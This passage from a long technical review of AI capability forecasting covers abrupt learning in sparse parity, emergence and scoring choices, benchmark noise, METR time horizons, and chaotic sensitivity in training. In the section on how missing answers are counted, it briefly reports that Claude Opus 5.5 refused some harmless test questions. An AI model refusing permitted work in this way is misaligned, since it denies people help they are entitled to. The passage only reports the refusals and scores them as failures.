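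Knowing only some of the relevant positions does not improve the guesses. Someone who knows two of three is still right only half the time, because the third bit is equally likely to change the answer or leave it unchanged. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of relevant positions. A string of 50 bits contains 1,225 pairs of positions, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. If there is some noise, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the length of the string and k is the number of relevant positions. On small problems, with up to 30 bits and up to four relevant positions, the networks came fairly close to this limit. In most of the experiments, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose rapidly.

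Barak and colleagues argue that gradient descent changes the parameters attached to the relevant bits slightly more than the others from the very start. These small differences build up over many steps but barely affect accuracy until they are large. If the networks had been searching at random until they got lucky, some runs would have succeeded almost immediately, and the researchers saw none that did in a million trials.

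One simplified network makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its output is a product of k weighted sums, each containing one relevant bit, and the weight on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With three relevant bits and equal weights w, the growth rate is w², while the useful signal in the output is w³. Starting from a weight of 0.01:

| Time | Weight on each relevant bit | Signal in the output |
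|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |

The weight grows throughout training, but nearly all of the signal appears at the end. Barak and colleagues proved that, with three or more relevant bits, a network of this kind has an error rate of at least 49% for almost all of training, and that this share of training approaches 100% as the strings get longer.

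A forecaster who watches only the loss therefore gets no warning. Someone who can inspect the parameters does better, because the largest change in any weight from its initial value grew steadily while accuracy was flat. However, Barak and colleagues knew what sort of solution to look for, and this change can be measured only once training has begun. A forecast made before training depends heavily on k. If learning time grows as n^k, underestimating k by one on a 50-bit problem makes the predicted learning time too short by a factor of 50.

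It is unclear how much of ordinary language resembles sparse parity. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually learn internal features before suddenly mastering a task, but the tasks are again artificial. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links several abrupt abilities in Pythia to changes in which earlier tokens the model draws on. The timing of these changes varied with the random seed.

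### Skills built from other skills

Many tasks need several skills at once, so an ability can appear abruptly even if each skill improves gradually. Suppose a task needs ten skills and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. Suppose also that failures are independent and that the error on each skill halves whenever developers use ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

| Parameters and data | Success at one skill | Success at all ten |
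|---|---|---|
| 1× | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10× | 80% | 11% |
| 100× | 90% | 35% |
| 1,000× | 95% | 60% |
| 10,000× | 97.5% | 78% |

Testing only the whole task shows almost no successes at the first size and a majority three steps later, but this rise could have been calculated in advance from tests of the separate skills. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) reports a similar effect in image generators trained on artificial pictures, where the ability to combine concepts appeared suddenly because it depended on the product of progress on each one.

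*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) reaches a more general result without assuming that failures are independent. It assumes that understanding a piece of text requires a random set of skills, that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and that errors on the questions closely track the model's loss above the irreducible level. Joining two pieces of text doubles the number of skills needed and at most doubles the error rate, so a model with half the error rate does at least as well on the joined texts as the original model did on single ones.

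The original Chinchilla constants imply that increasing parameters and data tenfold, which takes about a hundred times the compute, roughly halves the loss above the irreducible level. After such an increase, the theory guarantees the same performance on pairs of skills as it previously guaranteed on single skills. Another such increase extends the guarantee to groups of four. With 10,000 basic skills there are more than 400 trillion groups of four, far too many for the training text to include all of them, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways that do not appear in that text.

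Arora and Goyal call this "slow emergence", and it helps with forecasting average performance. But the guarantee covers only most combinations and does not identify the exceptions, so a forecaster cannot use the theory to tell whether a model will have a particular dangerous or valuable combination. The assumed link between loss and understanding is also only approximate. Arora and Goyal cite evidence that loss predicts performance on language tasks well across model sizes, but they note that two models with the same loss can perform somewhat differently.

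In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) describe a more definite threshold that arises from composition. They trained small language models on an invented language in which entities, such as people and objects, belong to classes that share properties. A model trained on sentences saying that men walk, that lawyers walk and that men can be stoic might infer that lawyers can be stoic too. If we link each entity to the properties it appears with in the training data, the model can in principle infer any pair connected by a chain of links.

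With few links, the chains form many small, separate clusters. According to the mathematics of percolation, which describes how connections spread through a network, one large cluster starts to form when the number of links passes roughly

√(number of entities × number of properties)

In the main experiment each class had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs would be enough. The theory also predicts that quadrupling the number of properties doubles the training needed to reach the threshold. Lubana and colleagues' results matched this prediction when they checked whether the models gave entities suitable properties.

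The prediction failed for a related ability, putting the words of scrambled sentences back in order. Quadrupling the number of properties delayed that ability about eightfold, and Lubana and colleagues could not explain why. A forecaster who knew the exact structure of the language would still have mispredicted when this ability would appear. At the threshold, the large cluster grows from nothing and performance bends upwards without jumping. Lubana and colleagues left tests on ordinary language models to future work.

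### The order in which models learn

If some skills depend on others, frequency alone cannot determine the order in which a network learns them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) therefore revises the quantization model so that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. The difficulty depends on what the network can already do. For example, calculating x⁸ is much easier for a network that has learned to square numbers.

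They tested this on tasks similar to sparse parity, some of which built on others. Networks learned the simpler tasks first when the composed tasks were only slightly more frequent than the simpler ones they built on. When the composed tasks were five times as frequent, networks learned most of them before the simpler ones, by a more direct route. The order in which networks learn the same tasks can therefore depend on the training data. Minniti and colleagues have not yet applied the theory to natural language, where nobody has a list of the skills or their difficulties.

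Real models nevertheless learn skills in a fairly consistent order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through the first trillion tokens of training. They tested the models on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, translating it, or turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. They counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 80%. The order of learning was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Models learned combined tasks no earlier than their component tasks in 54 of 76 cases, which supports the idea that complex abilities build on simpler ones but leaves 22 exceptions.

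A forecaster could use the order in which one model learned simple skills to predict which skill another will learn next. Predicting when it will learn that skill is harder, because models reached the same accuracy at different points in training. The order also became much less consistent when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at a fixed fraction of each model's own best score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that whether a training run learns a particular skill can depend on the random seed, so a typical order does not guarantee that a given run will learn it.

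Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change during training without using the model's scores on that task. They compared the model's internal activity on different tasks and assumed that tasks with similar activity would have similar learning curves. The predictions were fairly good, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. But each prediction relied on the model's scores on the other tasks at the same point in training, and recording the internal activity required examples that the model answered correctly. The method therefore cannot forecast a skill that no model has yet shown, though it can fill in missing measurements once a model has acquired the skill.

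## How the choice of test and score changes what can be predicted

Theories of abrupt learning explain it by what happens inside the network. But some of the jumps in published results come simply from how researchers scored the answers. Researchers can check for this by keeping the models fixed and changing only the test or the score.

### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term "emergent abilities". They collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better, and argued that nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from scores that give no credit for partly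 correct answers, and from tests with too few questions to detect rare successes.

Exact-match scoring, for example, counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^10, as with a task that needs ten skills. If p rises from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 in successively larger models, the exact-match score rises from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. Here, though, a different score would remove the steep rise. If researchers counted wrong tokens instead, the average would fall from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

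A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets half of the tokens right will produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time. A forecaster who sees only zeros has no trend to extrapolate, even if the models are steadily improving.

Exact match may still be the right score for addition, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and that score does rise steeply. If the 2023 argument is right, forecasters would do better to extrapolate the accuracy per token and calculate the exact-match score from it. That calculation magnifies errors, though. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per token and the model reaches only 93%, the exact-match score on a ten-token answer will be about 48% instead of 60%. Some jumps also remain with a smoother score, since Zhao and colleagues found that repeated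 training runs can fall into separate clusters even on continuous scores.

### From probabilities to a multiple-choice score

Multiple-choice tests don't require a model to get ten tokens right in a row, but their results are also hard to predict. To find out why, Schaeffer and colleagues ran models from five families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The models had 70 million to 13 billion parameters and included versions saved partway through training. For each question, the team measured how closely a model's score followed its training compute.

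The calculation of accuracy on one question has four stages:

1. The model assigns a log-probability to the right answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the right answer's share.
4. Accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 if it does not.

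On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The second stage did not change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. After the third stage, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and converting the shares into accuracy weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

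Most of the loss in predictability happens at the third stage because the result now also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 67% to 44%, and accuracy on the question has fallen from 1 to 0.

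Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute increases. But among cases with the same probability of the right answer, the probability of wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude. A scaling law for the probability of the right answer alone therefore cannot predict accuracy well.

A smoother score does not solve this problem. The Brier score, calculated here from the shares of all the options, followed compute almost as closely as the shares did, and more closely than accuracy did. But it could not restore the link to compute that was weakened at the third stage, when the wrong answers entered the calculation. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that these fluctuations do not simply cancel out over many questions. But they cite work by Gadre and colleagues in which averaging over dozens of benchmarks gave clearer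 trends, so the difficulty is probably greatest for forecasts about a single test.

None of the four stages is random. Someone who could predict the probability of every option on every question could calculate the accuracy exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer, but they do not show that such trends can be extrapolated. For now, this part of the error comes from ignorance, and reducing it would require far more measurements than fitting one curve to the loss does.

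### How many questions a test needs

The noise that comes from asking a limited number of questions, called sampling error, follows a simple formula. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its score is about 8 percentage points on a test of 40 questions and about 2 points on a test of 500. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. If models with true accuracies of 50% and 58% each answer their own random set of 40 questions, the weaker model will score higher about a fifth of the time. With 500 questions each, this happens less than 1% of the time.

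Related questions provide less information than independent ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. For a model that scored 68.7%, the formula, which treats the questions as independent, gives a 95% range of plus or minus 3.9 points. Kelly and colleagues allowed for the similarity within groups and reported plus or minus 4.4 points.

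### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The exam's main purpose was to compare how often a model is right on a single try with how often it is right every time. Each model answered each question six times, and Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries drawn from those six would all be correct. If a model answered five of the six correctly, this chance is only one in three, because most sets of four include the failure. Multiplying the chances for the four variants gives the probability of 16 correct answers in a row across the group.

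| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is the single-try score raised to the 16th power. All four models did much better than this, because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. A forecaster who predicted Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try score perfectly but assumed that failures were independent would have underestimated its consistent score by more than 30 points. Predicting both scores requires knowing how a model's failures are distributed across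 questions, as well as how many there are.

The numbers are a poor guide to how reliable these models are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong at least once. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, but the test still concentrates on known weaknesses, especially in interpreting images.

### How testers run the model

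A forecast of a test score is partly a forecast of how the testers will run the test. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much text they generate before answering. On Humanity's First Exam, raising this setting from minimal to high increased the single-try score of Gemini 3.6 Flash from 55.0% to 83.8%. Raising it from low to maximum increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 79.3% to 91.7%. Gemini 4 Neon scored about 97% at both low and high effort, so no single correction for effort works for every model.

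The effect also depends on the task. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low effort, its score for getting all 16 tries right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on images.

Small changes to a question can matter just as much. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three combined, although a manual check had found that all four followed the same logic and had clear answers. A test that included only one of the four could have made spatial reasoning look either nearly solved or far beyond the models' ability, depending on which one it used.

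Scores also depend on how missing answers are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer some harmless questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would have raised the model's all-16 score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### Faulty questions and exhausted tests

Writing questions with one clear answer is harder than it seems. Kelly and colleagues began their final audit with 251 groups of questions, each of which had passed a check that most people could solve the original version. They discarded 115 groups for problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer.

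Older benchmarks did not always have such checks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the test of knowledge across many subjects on which Gopher's score had jumped. Because of these errors, a model that knew every subject perfectly would score only about 93%. A forecaster who extended the trend towards 100% would be wrong even if the model improved as expected.

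A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between good models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Anyone could forecast the next model's score to within a few points without knowing anything about it, but the forecast would be useless.

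A stricter score can sometimes make a saturated test informative again. On a group of questions in the study by Kelly and colleagues, all 18 models had at least a 98.5% chance of answering correctly at least once in 16 tries, so that score barely separates the models. Calculated from the same answers, their chance of being right all 16 times ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Scores can also be too high because a model's training data include the test questions, a problem called contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected contamination when the INCITE models behaved slightly differently from the other four families. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions to limit it.

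### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks of very different lengths to compare weak and strong models on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, so the time horizon is not how long the model itself works.

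METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If it has no reliable human times, it estimates the length. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

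P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The model's 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, has values close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which give an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

When β is this small, h is very hard to measure. Lee reports that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If β is 0.6, a 5-hour horizon implies success on 40% of ten-hour tasks, and a 66-hour horizon implies 76%. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and with 31 tasks, sampling error alone gives the success rate a 95% range about 35 points wide. That is almost the whole gap between 40% and 76%, so ordinary sampling error in the success rate produces a 13-fold range in the horizon.

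The interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it, because none of the tasks took people more than 30 hours. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of how much longer a task it could complete. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

METR had already tried to fix this. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and more than doubled the number of long ones. This lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the next month, the top of the interval was more than five times the estimate.

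Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also switched to different software for running the tests. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but the switch had a fairly small effect on the horizons compared with the new tasks.

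### How much the time horizon depends on its assumptions

The assumed shape of the curve can affect estimates in unexpected ways. As an experiment, METR (2026) counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The failures on easy tasks had kept the curve shallow, and without them the best fit was a steeper curve that crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised some of their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

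In an earlier example, *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

METR also checked whether public tasks had inflated the results. When it used only private tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks this is more likely because a few tasks can have a large effect than because the model had been trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the difference came from five machine-learning research tasks, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model was also good at similar tasks elsewhere.

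The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Random errors probably make the best models' horizons too long, and METR's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. METR's times also leave out people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for those failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

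### METR's recent measurements

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR needed longer tasks, but these are difficult to produce. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes a reply from a METR team member, who describes a new set of tasks built with the research group Epoch AI and says that models had already partly saturated it during development.

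METR released a new version on November 20, 2026, with tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the announcement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That horizon is far outside the range METR could measure reliably in the spring.

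### What better tests can fix

Most of these errors can be reduced, but doing so is expensive. More questions reduce sampling error, and careful audits remove faulty questions. A forecast that specifies the prompts, tools and effort setting is much less affected by differences in elicitation. Long tasks probably add the most expense. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, having one person complete a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would also have to find experienced programmers who were free for a month.

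Better tests cannot determine how reliable a model must be before people say it can do a task. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours if it must succeed 50% of the time, but a little over one hour if it must succeed 80% of the time. A 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can easily check the work and try again, but someone who plans to leave the model unsupervised needs a much higher rate.

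People also have to decide what counts as success. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of that index could therefore have misled an employer about how well the models would do such work.

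The unit of measurement is also partly a matter of definition. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowing a task's difficulty for AI to rise unevenly with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

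*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every measure of AI ability has this problem. A higher score is usually good evidence that one model is better than another, but equal differences in score may not represent equal differences in ability. Forecasters can therefore predict which of two models will be better without agreeing on a scale, but a prediction that progress will speed up or slow down has a definite meaning only if it specifies the scale.

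## Chaos in training: experiments with tiny perturbations

A perfect test would remove measurement error from a forecast, but two runs of the same training recipe could still produce different models. Training may be chaotic, like the paths of air molecules, so that a tiny difference between the runs has large effects. Researchers have tested this by making tiny changes to neural networks and measuring the consequences.

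### How long a chaotic system stays predictable

Two copies of a chaotic system that start almost identically move apart exponentially, until they differ by about as much as the system allows. If the gap is d₀ at the start, then after time t it is about

d(t) = d₀ × exp(λt)

The constant λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and it is positive in a chaotic system. Now suppose that d₀ is the error in a forecaster's measurement of the starting point and D is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting d(t) equal to D and solving for t gives the prediction time:

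T = (1/λ) × ln(D/d₀)

Heninger (2023) did this calculation in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* for an idealised game in which a ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives off course by a small distance d, it hits a part of the disk that faces a slightly different direction. The bounce doubles this difference in angle, so the ball's new direction is off by at least 2d/R, where R is the radius. After the ball crosses a gap of length L, the error is at least 2Ld/R, which is 5d here. So λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

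An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents forecasts from getting much better, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

Better measurement helps little even before it reaches that limit, because T depends on the logarithm of the initial error. If the error is a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction lasts about three bounces, and measuring a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine bounces. Weather forecasting may follow a similar pattern. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) note that short-range forecasts seem to have improved at a steady rate, and guess that this took exponentially more computing.

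### Changing a single parameter

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They then repeated the training exactly, except that they changed one parameter by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one epoch (one pass through the training pictures), the two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three epochs, one network scored 41.3% and the other 30.9%. By the end of training, the gap had almost disappeared, with scores of 90.1% and 90.0%.

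When Summers and Dinneen trained many networks from different random starting parameters, the networks had similar scores, but pairs of them gave different answers for about 10.7% of the test pictures. Changing one parameter by the smallest possible amount caused roughly as much variation as changing all of them.

Sensitivity to tiny perturbations makes it harder to predict a training run by doing a trial run first, even with the same seed. Some widely used software for graphics chips does arithmetic in a slightly different order each time, which introduces tiny rounding differences. Summers and Dinneen found that these differences alone caused as much variation between runs as changing the seed. On the small systems they used, they could make runs exactly repeatable by switching this behaviour off, but training was then about 15% slower.

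### When small changes matter most

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, examined how the effect of a small change depends on when it happens. Their method had four steps:

1. Train a network up to a chosen moment.
2. Copy it and slightly change the copy's parameters.
3. Finish training both networks on the same data in the same order, with identical random choices.
4. Compare the finished networks.

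Because both networks had the same randomness after the split, any difference between them had to come from the change in step 2.

The simplest comparison was the distance between the two sets of parameters. The researchers also blended the networks by averaging their parameters in different proportions. If every blend performs well, the two networks are in the same valley of the loss landscape, an imaginary surface whose height at each point is the loss for those parameter values. If the blends perform worse than the originals, the networks are in separate valleys, and the largest increase in loss is called the loss barrier. Finally, the researchers compared the networks' internal activity on the same inputs.

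In the main experiment, again on CIFAR-10, changing a single parameter at the start of training was enough to send the networks into separate valleys. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the network's initial random parameters produced any barrier.

Networks can also look different while computing the same thing, because reordering the neurons within a layer does not affect the output. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the neurons to make each pair of networks match, but this did not lower the barriers. The networks' internal activity differed too, so the small changes had probably led them to solve the task in different ways. Even so, test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% across all the training set-ups.

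The networks' divergence did not meet the textbook definition of chaos, because neither the distance between them nor the loss barrier grew exponentially during training. The growth curves for large and small changes were also almost indistinguishable, whereas in a chaotic system a smaller initial gap takes longer to reach a given size. The formula for T therefore does not describe these runs, although they were extremely sensitive to their starting points.

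In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a similar early period of sensitivity by making changes of size 10⁻⁷ at different times while training two types of image classifier. For one type, changes during roughly the first 2,500 steps led to separate valleys and different answers, while later changes had little effect. For the other, the transition came after about 100 to 500 steps. A forecaster who could inspect a network after this period would know much more about where it would end up than one who saw only its initial parameters.

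Sensitivity can return when developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a new task. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks tolerated much larger changes than new ones, but more pretraining did not always make them more stable. On two of the five tasks they tested with the language model BERT, the version with the most pretraining was the most sensitive. A language model with about a billion parameters showed the same pattern when trained on mathematics problems. Experiments on pretraining alone may therefore understate how much variation post-training adds.

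### The effect of the learning rate

Some networks do show exponential divergence, depending on the learning rate, which sets how far gradient descent moves the parameters at each step. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa, 2024) studied a network with only 83 parameters that learned to identify species of iris. Each step used all the training data, which removed the usual randomness of choosing small batches. At a learning rate of 0.01, slightly different copies of the network drifted apart, but not exponentially, and their loss curves coincided. At a learning rate of 1, most starting points led to exponential divergence, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.33 per step, which means a gap grows a hundred-million-fold in about 56 steps.

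Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, found the same effect in a network with about 50,000 parameters that learned to read handwritten digits. At a learning rate of 10, the exponent was about 0.68 per epoch, so the gap between two copies nearly doubled every epoch. Starting the copies a thousand times closer together would have delayed their separation by only about ten epochs. The exponential growth stopped after about 30 epochs, by which time the copies were far apart.

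The network learned fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where almost every starting point led to chaos. If the same holds for larger systems, developers who want fast training may have to accept some unpredictability in the final parameters. But both studies used very small networks and processed all the data at each step. Kwok and colleagues trained larger networks on small batches, as developers usually do, which may explain why they saw no exponential growth.

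At even higher learning rates, training can fail altogether. Suppose a system has to find two numbers whose product is 1, and both numbers start at 2. Their product is 4, which is too large by 3. If the loss is half the squared error, the first step of gradient descent subtracts 6 times the learning rate from each number. With a learning rate of 2/3, both numbers jump to −2, then back to 2, and keep alternating forever. With a learning rate of 0.6, they settle at −1, which solves the problem, but with 0.7 their magnitudes grow without limit.

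*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) analysed a general version of this problem, in which two lists of numbers must combine to give a target value. The paper calculated the critical learning rate for almost every starting point, and proved that near this limit the choice of solution is chaotic. Any starting point on the boundary between success and failure has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to very different solutions, some with arbitrarily large numbers. Knowing the starting point more precisely does not help at all here, whereas in pinball it lets you predict a few more bounces.

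Developers often add a penalty that discourages large parameters. In Liang and Montúfar's problem, such a penalty turns the boundary between success and failure into a fractal, a shape with similar fine detail at every scale. A forecaster who measured a starting point near this boundary imperfectly could not tell whether training would succeed.

These results still allow forecasts of performance. All the best solutions to Liang and Montúfar's problem have the same loss, so a forecaster can predict how well the best solutions perform without knowing which one gradient descent will find. The forecast can fail if training fails, but developers can usually prevent that by lowering the learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained each version of a 111-million-parameter language model five times with different seeds. The final loss varied very little, except when training kept the highest learning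 rate throughout. In that case, the loss sometimes jumped suddenly and some models did not fully recover.

### Different networks with nearly the same performance

Chaos limits capability forecasts only if it affects what models can do. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) point out in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* that very different parameters can give almost the same accuracy. Similarly, climate can be predictable when weather is not. According to Heninger and Johnson, detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the location give better predictions. The averages still work because they don't depend on today's atmospheric conditions.

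*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) contains the most thorough measurements of how much accuracy varies between training runs. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe but different random seeds. Their accuracy averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst. Most of this variation was luck with the particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in half, the networks in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

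The overall score varies so little because errors on different pictures are almost independent, so chance differences largely average out over the 10,000 test pictures. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of the networks correctly identified one difficult picture and 60.7% correctly identified another. If these successes were independent, 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did.

Independent errors alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The remaining variation is

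√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points

This is Jordan's estimate of how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. The result was almost the same for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A network's overall accuracy is therefore more predictable than its answer on any individual picture.

The pretraining loss of language models also varies very little between runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 over five runs of a model with 50 million parameters. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on each of three separate samples of text. The standard deviation was between 0.0002 and 0.0032, depending on the settings, for losses of about 3.

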